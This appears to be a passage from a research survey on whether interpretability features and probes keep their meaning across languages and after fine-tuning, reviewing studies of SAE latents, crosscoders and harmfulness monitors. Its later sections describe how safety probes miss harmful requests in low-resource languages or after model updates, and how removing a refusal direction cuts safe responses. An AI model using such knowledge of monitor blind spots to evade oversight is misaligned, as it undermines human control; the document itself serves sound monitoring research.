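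A latent that does respond to one language may still depend on the script the language is written in. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, used the same entropy measure to find latents and neurons associated with languages such as Hindi and Chinese. They then converted the texts to Latin letters and repeated the search. The overlap between the two sets was typically below 0.3, and the overlap with the English set was close to zero. Shuffling the words in each sentence usually changed the sets much less. The separation between scripts persisted in Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, which could translate romanised text reasonably well, so it probably wasn't caused by a failure to understand the text.

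Even configural invariance fails for these latents, because different latents respond to the same language in different scripts. "Hindi in Devanagari letters" would be a more accurate name for many of them than "Hindi". This is consistent with the overlap of 0.73 that Karne found between the Serbian versions. Verma and colleagues counted only units selective for a language, whereas Karne counted every active latent, and many of those may respond to content. Romanised Hindi from an automatic converter is also much less natural than Serbian in Latin letters, which people write every day.

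### Shared grammar

Many languages express grammatical concepts such as past tense and plural number with entirely different word forms. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) trained probes for such concepts in 23 languages on the middle layer of Llama 3 8B and Aya 23 8B. They then found the 32 SAE latents that most influenced each probe's output. Up to 50% of these latents were shared across languages, depending on the concept. One latent was among the most influential in all 15 languages that had grammatical gender.

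The probes depended heavily on the shared latents. When Brinkmann and colleagues ablated every latent that was influential in at least two languages, the average accuracy of the Llama 3 probes fell to 61%. Ablating only the most widely shared quarter of these latents lowered it to 64%. Llama 3 and the SAEs were trained mostly on English text, so a model does not seem to need a balanced mixture of languages to develop shared grammatical features.

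The study also provides some discriminant evidence. Different grammatical values, such as plural and past, shared 13.9% of their multilingual latents on average. Singular and masculine shared 40.6%, probably because many languages mark both with the same pronoun or ending. A latent labelled "singular" on the basis of examples in such languages could therefore partly track masculine gender.

Brinkmann and colleagues tested configural invariance by asking whether the same latents affect a concept in each language. A latent can be among the 32 most influential in two languages and still respond twice as strongly in one, so metric and scalar invariance remain untested. When they steered single latents during translation between English, French, German and Turkish, the output often switched to the intended tense, number or gender and seldom changed in other respects. But they had to tune the steering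 strength separately for each concept and language, and some latents that strongly affected a probe had less effect on the text the model produced.

Probes trained in one language and tested in another give mixed results. In *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026), probes for negation transferred with high accuracy between most pairs of four languages. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) reports that, in all five models tested, probes for whether a sentence is grammatical succeeded less often across languages than within one. The size of the drop varied greatly, however, and the Llama models seemed to have a general encoding.

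### Latents that start a translation

A latent that is active in several languages may still do different things in each. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrence Is Not Enough*, tested this with latents that seemed to make a model start translating. Xinwei Wu and others had found such latents in Gemma 2, using English instructions and English source texts. Nguyen and colleagues repeated the search in Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 3 4B in four settings:

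- English to Chinese, with instructions in English
- Chinese to English, with instructions in Chinese
- Chinese to Japanese, with instructions in Chinese
- Chinese to Japanese, with instructions in English

In each setting, they selected the latents with the highest average strength among those active in more than 60% of cases at one of three prompt positions. They then ablated each latent and kept it if the resulting changes to the activations lay almost entirely along one direction. In each model, 22 latents passed in all four settings; the matching count is a coincidence.

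The next step was to double each latent's strength or set it to zero on 862 new examples and score the translations with COMET. COMET is a neural network, trained on human ratings, that scores a translation by comparing it with the source text and a reference translation. If a latent starts translation, then in every setting doubling it should raise the score and zeroing it should lower the score.

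In Gemma 2, only latent 5717 in layer 10 followed this pattern. Doubling it raised COMET by 2.3 to 5.2 points, and ablating it lowered the score by 0.5 to 5.9. In Gemma 3, Nguyen and colleagues again singled out one latent, number 2456 in layer 20. Doubling it raised the score by 0.6 to 2.2 points, and ablating it lowered the score by 3.3 to 4.2. This latent stands out less than they suggest, because six of the other 21 latents also had effects with the expected signs in all four settings, though these were mostly weaker. Ablating another latent lowered the score by 10 to 20 points, but doubling it also made translations worse, so a researcher who had tried only ablation would have chosen the wrong latent.

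Nguyen and colleagues then tested the two chosen latents in 23 settings, which added Arabic, Russian and Vietnamese. In Gemma 2, doubling improved the score and ablation lowered it in all 23. In Gemma 3, doubling gave a statistically significant improvement in 19 and ablation a significant loss in 22. Neither had a clear effect in Gemma 3 when translating from Arabic to English with Arabic instructions.

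The Gemma 2 latent seems to affect whether the model starts translating. In the first setting, 36% of the model's outputs were not in Chinese or were too unclear to classify. Doubling the latent reduced this to 22%, and ablating it raised it to 53%. In one example, the ablated model described the English source text in English instead of translating it. Doubling the latent had only small, inconsistent effects on summarising texts and finding names in them, so it does not seem to improve work in other languages generally.

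The effect therefore had the same sign in nearly every setting, but its size varied. In Gemma 2, the gain from doubling ranged from 1.0 to 7.5 points. This spread is hard to interpret because the model had less room to improve in settings where it already translated better. The study did not compare how strongly the latents activated in different languages, so it did not test measurement invariance in Meredith's sense. The other latents may still reliably indicate that a prompt asks for a translation. Their weak effects count against the name "starts translation", at least for each latent acting alone, since Nguyen and colleagues did not change several at once.

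### Harmful requests and the choice of threshold

Failures of invariance affect monitors that look for harmful requests. Aziz and colleagues (2026) found that a harmfulness direction separated harmful from harmless requests almost as well in low-resource languages as in English, even though the models' refusal rate fell from 87.9% to 43.9%. Resetting the decision threshold with a few examples from each language recovered many of the lost refusals. This pattern would occur if only scalar invariance failed. If every Swahili score were two points lower than its English equivalent, the AUROC within Swahili would not change, but a threshold set on English text would miss many harmful requests. A high AUROC in each language is therefore no evidence of equal intercepts, or of equal loadings, because halving every score also leaves the ranking unchanged.

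Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, argue that probes may rank harmful requests above harmless ones across languages only in easy tests. They trained probes on English activations from Qwen2.5 7B and applied them unchanged to nine other languages. When the harmless examples were ordinary instructions, the AUROC was at least 0.977 in every language. They then tested the probes on XSTest, whose harmless requests are worded like harmful ones. The AUROC was 0.993 in French, but it fell to 0.79 in Swahili and Telugu and to 0.56 in Amharic. Results for a second model, Aya Expanse 8B, were similar. (Balani and Panda at one point describe the 200 XSTest requests they label harmful as safe, but these are the unsafe ones.)

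Poor machine translation could explain some of this. But Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese had similar translation quality scores, and the AUROC fell by 0.21 in Telugu, 0.04 in Arabic and 0.02 in Vietnamese. The probe also tended to do worse in languages whose words split into more tokens, and nine languages are too few to separate that effect from a shortage of training text. Balani and Panda conclude that the model's representation of harmfulness itself degrades. But they did not train new probes in the languages where the English probe did worse, so the information may still be in the activations, along a direction that the English probe does not measure.

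## Whether features keep their meaning after fine-tuning

Developers fine-tune a finished model by training it further on a smaller set of examples, for instance to turn a base model into an assistant. The same text then produces different activations, so anyone who labelled a latent or trained a probe on the old version has to work out whether its scores on the new one still mean the same thing.

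### Three reasons for a changed score

Suppose fine-tuning raises the average strength of a "deception" feature from 4 to 6. In the linear model used to test invariance, the old average might come from an intercept of 0, a loading of 2 and a concept level of 2. The level may have risen to 3. Or the level may still be 2 and the loading may have risen to 3, so that the same amount of deception gives a higher average strength. Or the feature may have started to respond to fiction as well, in which case "deception" is no longer the right name.

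Organisational psychologists met this problem when they gave staff the same questionnaire before and after a training programme. Golembiewski, Billingsley and Yeager named three types of change in 1976, which Bedeian, Armenakis and Gibson (1980), in *The Measurement and Control of Beta Change*, define as follows:

- Alpha change is a real change in the thing being measured.
- Beta change is a change in the respondent's scale. Someone who rates a behaviour as 2 before the programme rates identical behaviour as 3 afterwards.
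- Gamma change is a change in how the respondent understands the concept. "Peer leadership" may mean something different after a course on the subject.

Researchers have to rule out gamma change before they look for beta change, because rescaling a score is pointless if it now measures something else. Only the change that remains after both checks is alpha change. *Longitudinal Internal Validity of the Quality of Life after Brain Injury* treats a failure of configural invariance as a sign that the concept was redefined (gamma change), and unequal thresholds as a sign that the scale was recalibrated (beta change).

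Bedeian and colleagues proposed detecting beta change by asking respondents to rate both actual and ideal conditions. They argued that ideal ratings cannot show alpha change, so a systematic shift in them means that respondents have recalibrated the scale. They fitted a line through each respondent's ideal ratings from before and after the programme, then used it to convert the earlier ratings of actual conditions to the new scale.

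Texts that people have already labelled could show how fine-tuning changes a feature's scale. Suppose the feature's strengths on these texts before and after fine-tuning follow the line new = 0.5 + 1.5 × old, and its average on an AI agent's transcripts rises from 2 to 3.5. Converting the old average to the new scale gives 0.5 + 1.5 × 2 = 3.5, so the change in scale explains the whole rise.

This works if the label describes the text, because fine-tuning cannot change how much deception a passage contains. If a feature's score on the same passage changes, the cause must be beta or gamma change. If the label describes what the model infers about the passage, fine-tuning may change that, so alpha change is also possible and no passage is a safe anchor.

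Studies of training often assume alpha change, meaning a change in the level of a concept measured on a scale that stays the same. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) follows the latents of a fixed SAE through training and treats a rise in a latent's mean activation as amplification of the feature. But the mean would also rise if training only made the model encode the same concept more strongly along that latent's direction.

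### Sparse codes after fine-tuning

Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fine-tuned copies of Gemma 3 1B, in a version that already followed instructions, on four separate tasks. One was MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs for testing logical inference. Chopra ran 100 held-out examples through the model before and after training, encoded both sets of activations with the same frozen SAE, and calculated the cosine similarity between the two versions:

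| Layer | Raw activations | Codes from an SAE with 262,144 latents |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.996 | 0.874 |
| 13 | 0.992 | 0.830 |
| 22 | 0.960 | 0.557 |

The paper's introduction gives 0.509 for the last figure, without naming the dictionary size. The other tasks showed the same pattern. Chopra concludes that meaning changes a lot even though activations stay stable, but much of the gap could come from how the two similarities are calculated.

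An SAE's thresholds can turn a small shift in its latents' inputs into a large shift in its codes. Suppose two latents each need an input above 1 to fire. Their inputs are 1.1 and 0.9 before fine-tuning, and 0.9 and 1.1 afterwards. The two pairs of inputs have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but the resulting codes, (1.1, 0) and (0, 1.1), have a cosine similarity of 0.

The raw cosine can also make a shift look too small. Suppose every activation has a shared component of length 5 and a perpendicular component of length 1 that depends on the text. If the text-dependent components of two unrelated texts are perpendicular to each other, the cosine between their activations is still 25/26, or about 0.96. The SAE subtracts a constant vector before encoding, which can remove much of a shared component. A raw cosine of 0.96 is therefore weak evidence that fine-tuning left the representation unchanged,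 and Chopra does not report the cosine between unrelated texts for comparison.

Chopra also shifted the original activations along the main directions in which fine-tuning had changed them, and counted how many latents switched on or off. The experiment had no control that shifted the activations equally far in random directions, so it cannot show that fine-tuning disturbs latents more than a random shift of the same size would.

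Random noise might be too easy a control. *Sensitivity of sparse codes to image distortions* (2022) found that sparse codes for images reacted most to slight distortions of the image and least to noise, after allowing for the size of the change. Fine-tuning could therefore have a larger effect than noise just because it moves activations in a structured way. A stricter control would use a structured change that should leave the concept alone, such as rewording the text. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) examines latents that are active for a noun but become inactive even when the prompt only adds adjectives that fit it. A TopK SAE limits how many latents can be active at once, so newly active latents displace others, but the JumpReLU SAEs that Chopra used have no such limit.

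Two of Chopra's more specific conclusions rest on very little data. Chopra infers from automatic labels that training on MultiNLI disturbed latents for computer code, but only four of ten latents at layer 22 had such labels, and nobody had rechecked them on the fine-tuned model. Chopra also concludes that safety training mainly affects early layers, because it disturbed 30 latents at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22. But the method listed ten latents for each direction of change it singled out, so the comparison is really between three directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22.

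The change may also be less widespread in other models. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Qwen2.5 7B on mathematical reasoning mainly shifted a small subset of latents.

### Dictionaries from the base model

Earlier work had suggested that SAEs still work fairly well after a model is fine-tuned. In *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models* (2024), Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues replaced the activations at one layer of a chat model with an SAE's reconstructions and measured how well the model still predicted text. On Mistral 7B, an SAE trained on the base model preserved 98.85% of the chat model's performance, compared with 99.01% for one trained on the chat model itself.

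This measure is lenient because its 0% baseline sets the activations to zero, which raised the chat model's prediction loss from 1.70 to 10.37. Even a mediocre reconstruction would therefore score highly, and a good one does not show that any latent kept its meaning. Kissane and colleagues also left out activations with unusually large values, which made up fewer than 1% of the total and transferred badly. The SAEs did not transfer on Gemma v1 2B, whose base and chat weights differ unusually widely.

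In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained TopK SAEs on six base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families and compared which latents reconstructed the activations of the base and chat models. Switching from ordinary text to chat data increased the unexplained variance by about 5%, and switching from the base model to the chat model added only 2–3%. On the 13–17% of tokens where the two models' activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, the SAEs still captured much of what was new in the chat model's activations. However, the overlap between the latents active in the two models on these tokens was only 0.1 to 0.5, on the same index Karne used for languages.

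Galichin and colleagues call this feature drift, and argue that fine-tuning mostly makes existing features fire in new places instead of creating new ones. They tested the idea on refusals in Gemma 2 2B. They approximated the chat model's refusal direction using the 64 latents that best distinguished harmful from harmless requests in that model. Removing this direction cut the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%. Removing a direction built from the 64 best latents in the base model cut it only to about 70%, and the two sets shared only five latents. Part of this difference may come from the prompts, because the base model had no chat format and the researchers had to take its activations at a different kind of token.

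If they are right, an SAE can remain useful while its labels go out of date. An automatic label describes the texts on which a latent fired in the base model. If a latent fired on legal warnings in the base model but fires on requests for weapons in the chat model, it needs a new label, even though its direction is the same. It is also unclear whether this is gamma change, because the latent may have stood for "danger" all along, and the chat model may detect danger in more places. On the model reading, that would be alpha change.

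### Chat-only latents in crosscoders

A crosscoder compares two models by training one dictionary on the activations of both. For each text x, latent j has a single strength f_j(x), but it has a separate direction for each model:

ĥ_base = Σ_j f_j(x) d_j^base + b_base

ĥ_chat = Σ_j f_j(x) d_j^chat + b_chat

If training shrinks a latent's base direction to zero, the latent contributes only to the chat model. Lindsey and colleagues, who introduced crosscoders in 2024, found many such "chat-only" latents, which seemed to represent concepts that fine-tuning had created.

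Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that many of them were artefacts of the sparsity penalty. For each latent, the original crosscoder penalises

f_j(x) (‖d_j^base‖ + ‖d_j^chat‖).

The penalty can erase a concept's direction from the model where the concept is weaker, which is called complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept's direction has a length of 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model, its latent has a strength of 1, and the penalty has a weight of 0.6. Shortening a direction by m adds m² to the squared error and lowers the penalty by 0.6m, so the total is lowest when each direction is shortened by 0.3. The chat direction keeps a length of 0.7 and the base direction disappears. The latent then looks chat-only, even though the base model has the concept at 30% of the chat model's strength.

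The penalty also permits latent decoupling, in which the base model represents a chat-only latent's concept through other latents. One shared latent with two directions of length 1 adds 2 to the penalty when its strength is 1. A chat-only latent and a base-only latent for the same concept add 1 each, so sharing a latent doesn't lower the penalty. Minder and colleagues found chat-only and base-only latents with identical directions.

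To detect both problems, they calculated what multiple of a latent's chat direction best fitted the base model's activations, and divided it by the corresponding multiple for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. They calculated this ratio separately for the crosscoder's reconstructions, to detect decoupling, and for its errors, to detect shrinkage. On Gemma 2 2B, most of the 3,176 chat-only latents in the original type of crosscoder failed these checks.

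A crosscoder that keeps a fixed number of latents active across each batch of texts largely avoided the artefacts. It puts no direct penalty on the length of a direction, and representing one concept with two latents takes up two of the available places. Minder and colleagues checked the result by adding latents to the base model's activations and passing the modified activations through the rest of the chat model. Near the start of a response, adding the more chat-specific half of the tested latents closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's own predictions, compared with 6% for the other half. In the original crosscoder, latents whose direction lengths made them seem more chat-specific did no better than the rest.

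Even a latent that passes every check may not represent a new concept. One chat-only latent fired when the user had stated something false. The base model may lack this concept, or it may represent it on different texts. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder cannot distinguish these cases, because it gives each latent a single activation strength for both models. About 40% of the chat-only latents fired mainly on the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's, which matter much more in a chat model than in a base model. A latent labelled "false information" could therefore represent a concept the base model already has, but at a new position in the text.

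### Frozen and refitted probes

After fine-tuning a model, researchers can keep a probe's old weights or train new ones on the new version of the model. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, compared the two options during reinforcement learning on code, using published checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. Their prompts paired several names with tasks, added distracting words and then asked for one name's task. The probes predicted this task from the activation at the end of the question. Accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714 for a probe frozen at the start and to 0.792 for one refitted at each checkpoint.

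Refitting recovered 0.078 of the 0.150 that the frozen probe had lost. Ravulapalli and Chadha warn against attributing this part to a rotated direction and the other 0.072 to lost information. A small example shows why. Suppose two numbers in an activation each equal +1 or −1 depending on a yes-or-no label, plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. A probe that adds them is right 92% of the time. If training removes the label from the second number and leaves only noise, the frozen probe still adds both numbers and drops to 76%, while a refitted probe ignores the second and reaches 84%. The losses are 0.16 and 0.08, almost the same as in the experiment, but no direction has rotated. The frozen probe does worse than the refitted one because it still gives weight to a number that no longer carries information.

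The comparison shows that the later activations held information the frozen probe missed. It is less certain that the refitted probe's accuracy fell, because another test in the paper showed no clear trend for a refitted probe during the same training.

Information survived better in a larger study, *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026). Duan trained probes for four safety-related properties on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B, then applied them unchanged to updated versions of each model. Quantisation, which stores numbers less precisely to save memory, lowered the probes' AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of cases. Fine-tuning with LoRA did so in 43%, and fine-tuning a quantised model in 54%. When Duan trained new probes in 42 of the cases, they recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. Most of the information was therefore still in the updated models, but in a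 form the old probes could not detect correctly.

The damage also depended on the concept. AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of cases for probes that detected personal data, but in only 8% for probes that separated unsafe requests from safe ones with similar wording. Two of the fine-tuning runs had trained the models to remove personal data from text, which may have changed the information those probes used.

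### Rotation without much loss

A probe can keep working after fine-tuning rotates the direction for its concept. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes for unsafe requests on four base models from the Qwen and Llama families. He applied each probe unchanged to the developer's chat version of the model and to a distilled version, which DeepSeek made by fine-tuning the base model on outputs from its reasoning model R1. The direction from the average safe request to the average unsafe one rotated by 17° to 35°. Yet the probes' AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on held-out types of request from XSTest, the dataset used for training, and by −0.015 to +0.053 on a separate dataset, OR-Bench.

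A rotation of this size need not reduce a probe's performance much. If the two classes form round clouds of equal spread, the share of their separation that a probe keeps is the cosine of the angle, or 87% for 30°. An AUROC of 0.93 would then fall only to about 0.90. On the distilled models, the probes kept 88–98% of the separation, more than the 82–86% predicted from the angles. A probe's score changes only when activations move along its weight vector, so some of the rotation was probably in directions that don't affect the score. Directions that Tsatsos built from unrelated labels, such as prompt length, rotated by similar amounts, so the rotation was not specific to safety.

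These results look more favourable than Duan's, but the two studies partly agree, since Duan's most stable probe also used XSTest. Both suggest that the distinction XSTest draws is robust to fine-tuning. Duan's other probes were less stable, so the same may not hold for every concept.

Beta change can occur even when AUROC is stable, just as intercepts can differ between languages even when AUROC is high in each. At their default threshold, the base-model probes flagged 29–42% of harmless but dangerous-sounding OR-Bench requests on the base models and 38–68% on the distilled models. This increase would happen if fine-tuning raised the scores of safe and unsafe requests together. The high rate on the base models also shows that the probes partly measured how dangerous a request sounds, so a probe can transfer well even if its name was inaccurate before fine-tuning.

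The position in the prompt where a probe reads activations may also matter. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked six base models and their fine-tuned versions whether German texts were written by a person or by an AI. Probes separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' own answers did not, and fine-tuning made those answers worse on average. For two of the models, Laubrock had checkpoints from each stage of training and copied activations from one checkpoint to another. From the middle layers onwards, this transferred the change in behaviour when the activations were copied at positions after the text, where the model forms its answer, but not when they were copied at the text itself.

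Fine-tuning thus seems to have changed mainly how the models used their representation of the text to produce an answer. If so, a probe that reads the text positions should transfer better than one that reads the positions where the model forms its answer. This is consistent with Duan's check of 12 cases, in which the AUROC fell by 0.08 for probes on the model's response and by 0.03 for probes on the prompt.

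### Refitting the instrument or keeping it fixed

Refitting usually restores accuracy, but it can change what a probe measures. For example, a probe might separate requests for help with fraud from ordinary requests with an AUROC of 0.90 before developers fine-tune the model to refuse the fraudulent ones. After fine-tuning, the two groups differ both in whether they involve fraud and in whether the model is about to refuse. If refusal changes the activations more than fraud does, a probe refitted on the same labels will mostly track refusal, which is a gamma change. Its AUROC might rise to 0.99, yet it could miss a fraudulent request that the model is about to answer, which is the case a monitor most needs to catch.

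Keeping the weights fixed prevents this substitution, but the feature's meaning can still change because training can alter what the model represents along the old direction.

Duan tested a compromise that keeps the original probe and uses no labels. The method runs both versions of the model on the same texts, fits a map from the new activations to approximations of the old ones, and applies the original probe to the mapped activations. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it, though the standard was fairly generous: recovering half of the lost AUROC counted as a repair. Maps fitted to mismatched pairs of activations made the probes perform worse, so fitting a map does not by itself explain the improvement. For the personal-data probes, the AUROC returned to 0.853–0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update.

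The map is fitted without the labels, so nothing in the fitting particularly favors replacing fraud with refusal. If the probe is read as a measurement of the model, however, the map could hide a real change. If fine-tuning halved the strength with which a model represents danger, the map could double it again, and the probe's scores would stay the same. Mapping new activations onto old ones assumes that the concept has not changed on the texts used to fit the map, just as psychologists assume that their anchor questions are free of bias.

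An SAE can also be kept frozen or trained further on the new model's activations. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) does both to compare models trained on generated text with models trained on real text. If the extra training closes the gap between the two kinds of model, the paper attributes the gap to an outdated dictionary. Otherwise, it concludes that the representation has changed in a way that adapting the dictionary cannot undo. Kissane and colleagues needed only 5 million tokens to bring their base SAE to the quality of one trained on 800 million tokens from the chat model. But they did not check how interpretable the adapted latents were, and a latent can help to reconstruct activations again even if its meaning has changed.

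Psychology suggests a simpler solution for questions about text. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* describes a 1970s programme meant to reduce dogmatism. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic afterwards, though they said in interviews that the programme was beneficial. Howard and colleagues suspected that the participants' standards had changed, and proposed asking people after a programme to rate their earlier selves again, so that both ratings would use the same standard. Similarly, researchers who want to know whether fine-tuning made a model write more deceptively can run transcripts from both versions through the original model and its probe. This measures both sets with the same model and probe, although the probe must still work on the fine-tuned model's style of writing.

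This would not reveal what the fine-tuned model itself represents. To learn that, researchers need examples that separate the concept from its likely substitutes, as in the tests of truth probes. In the fraud case, these would be fraudulent requests that the fine-tuned model answers and harmless requests that it refuses.
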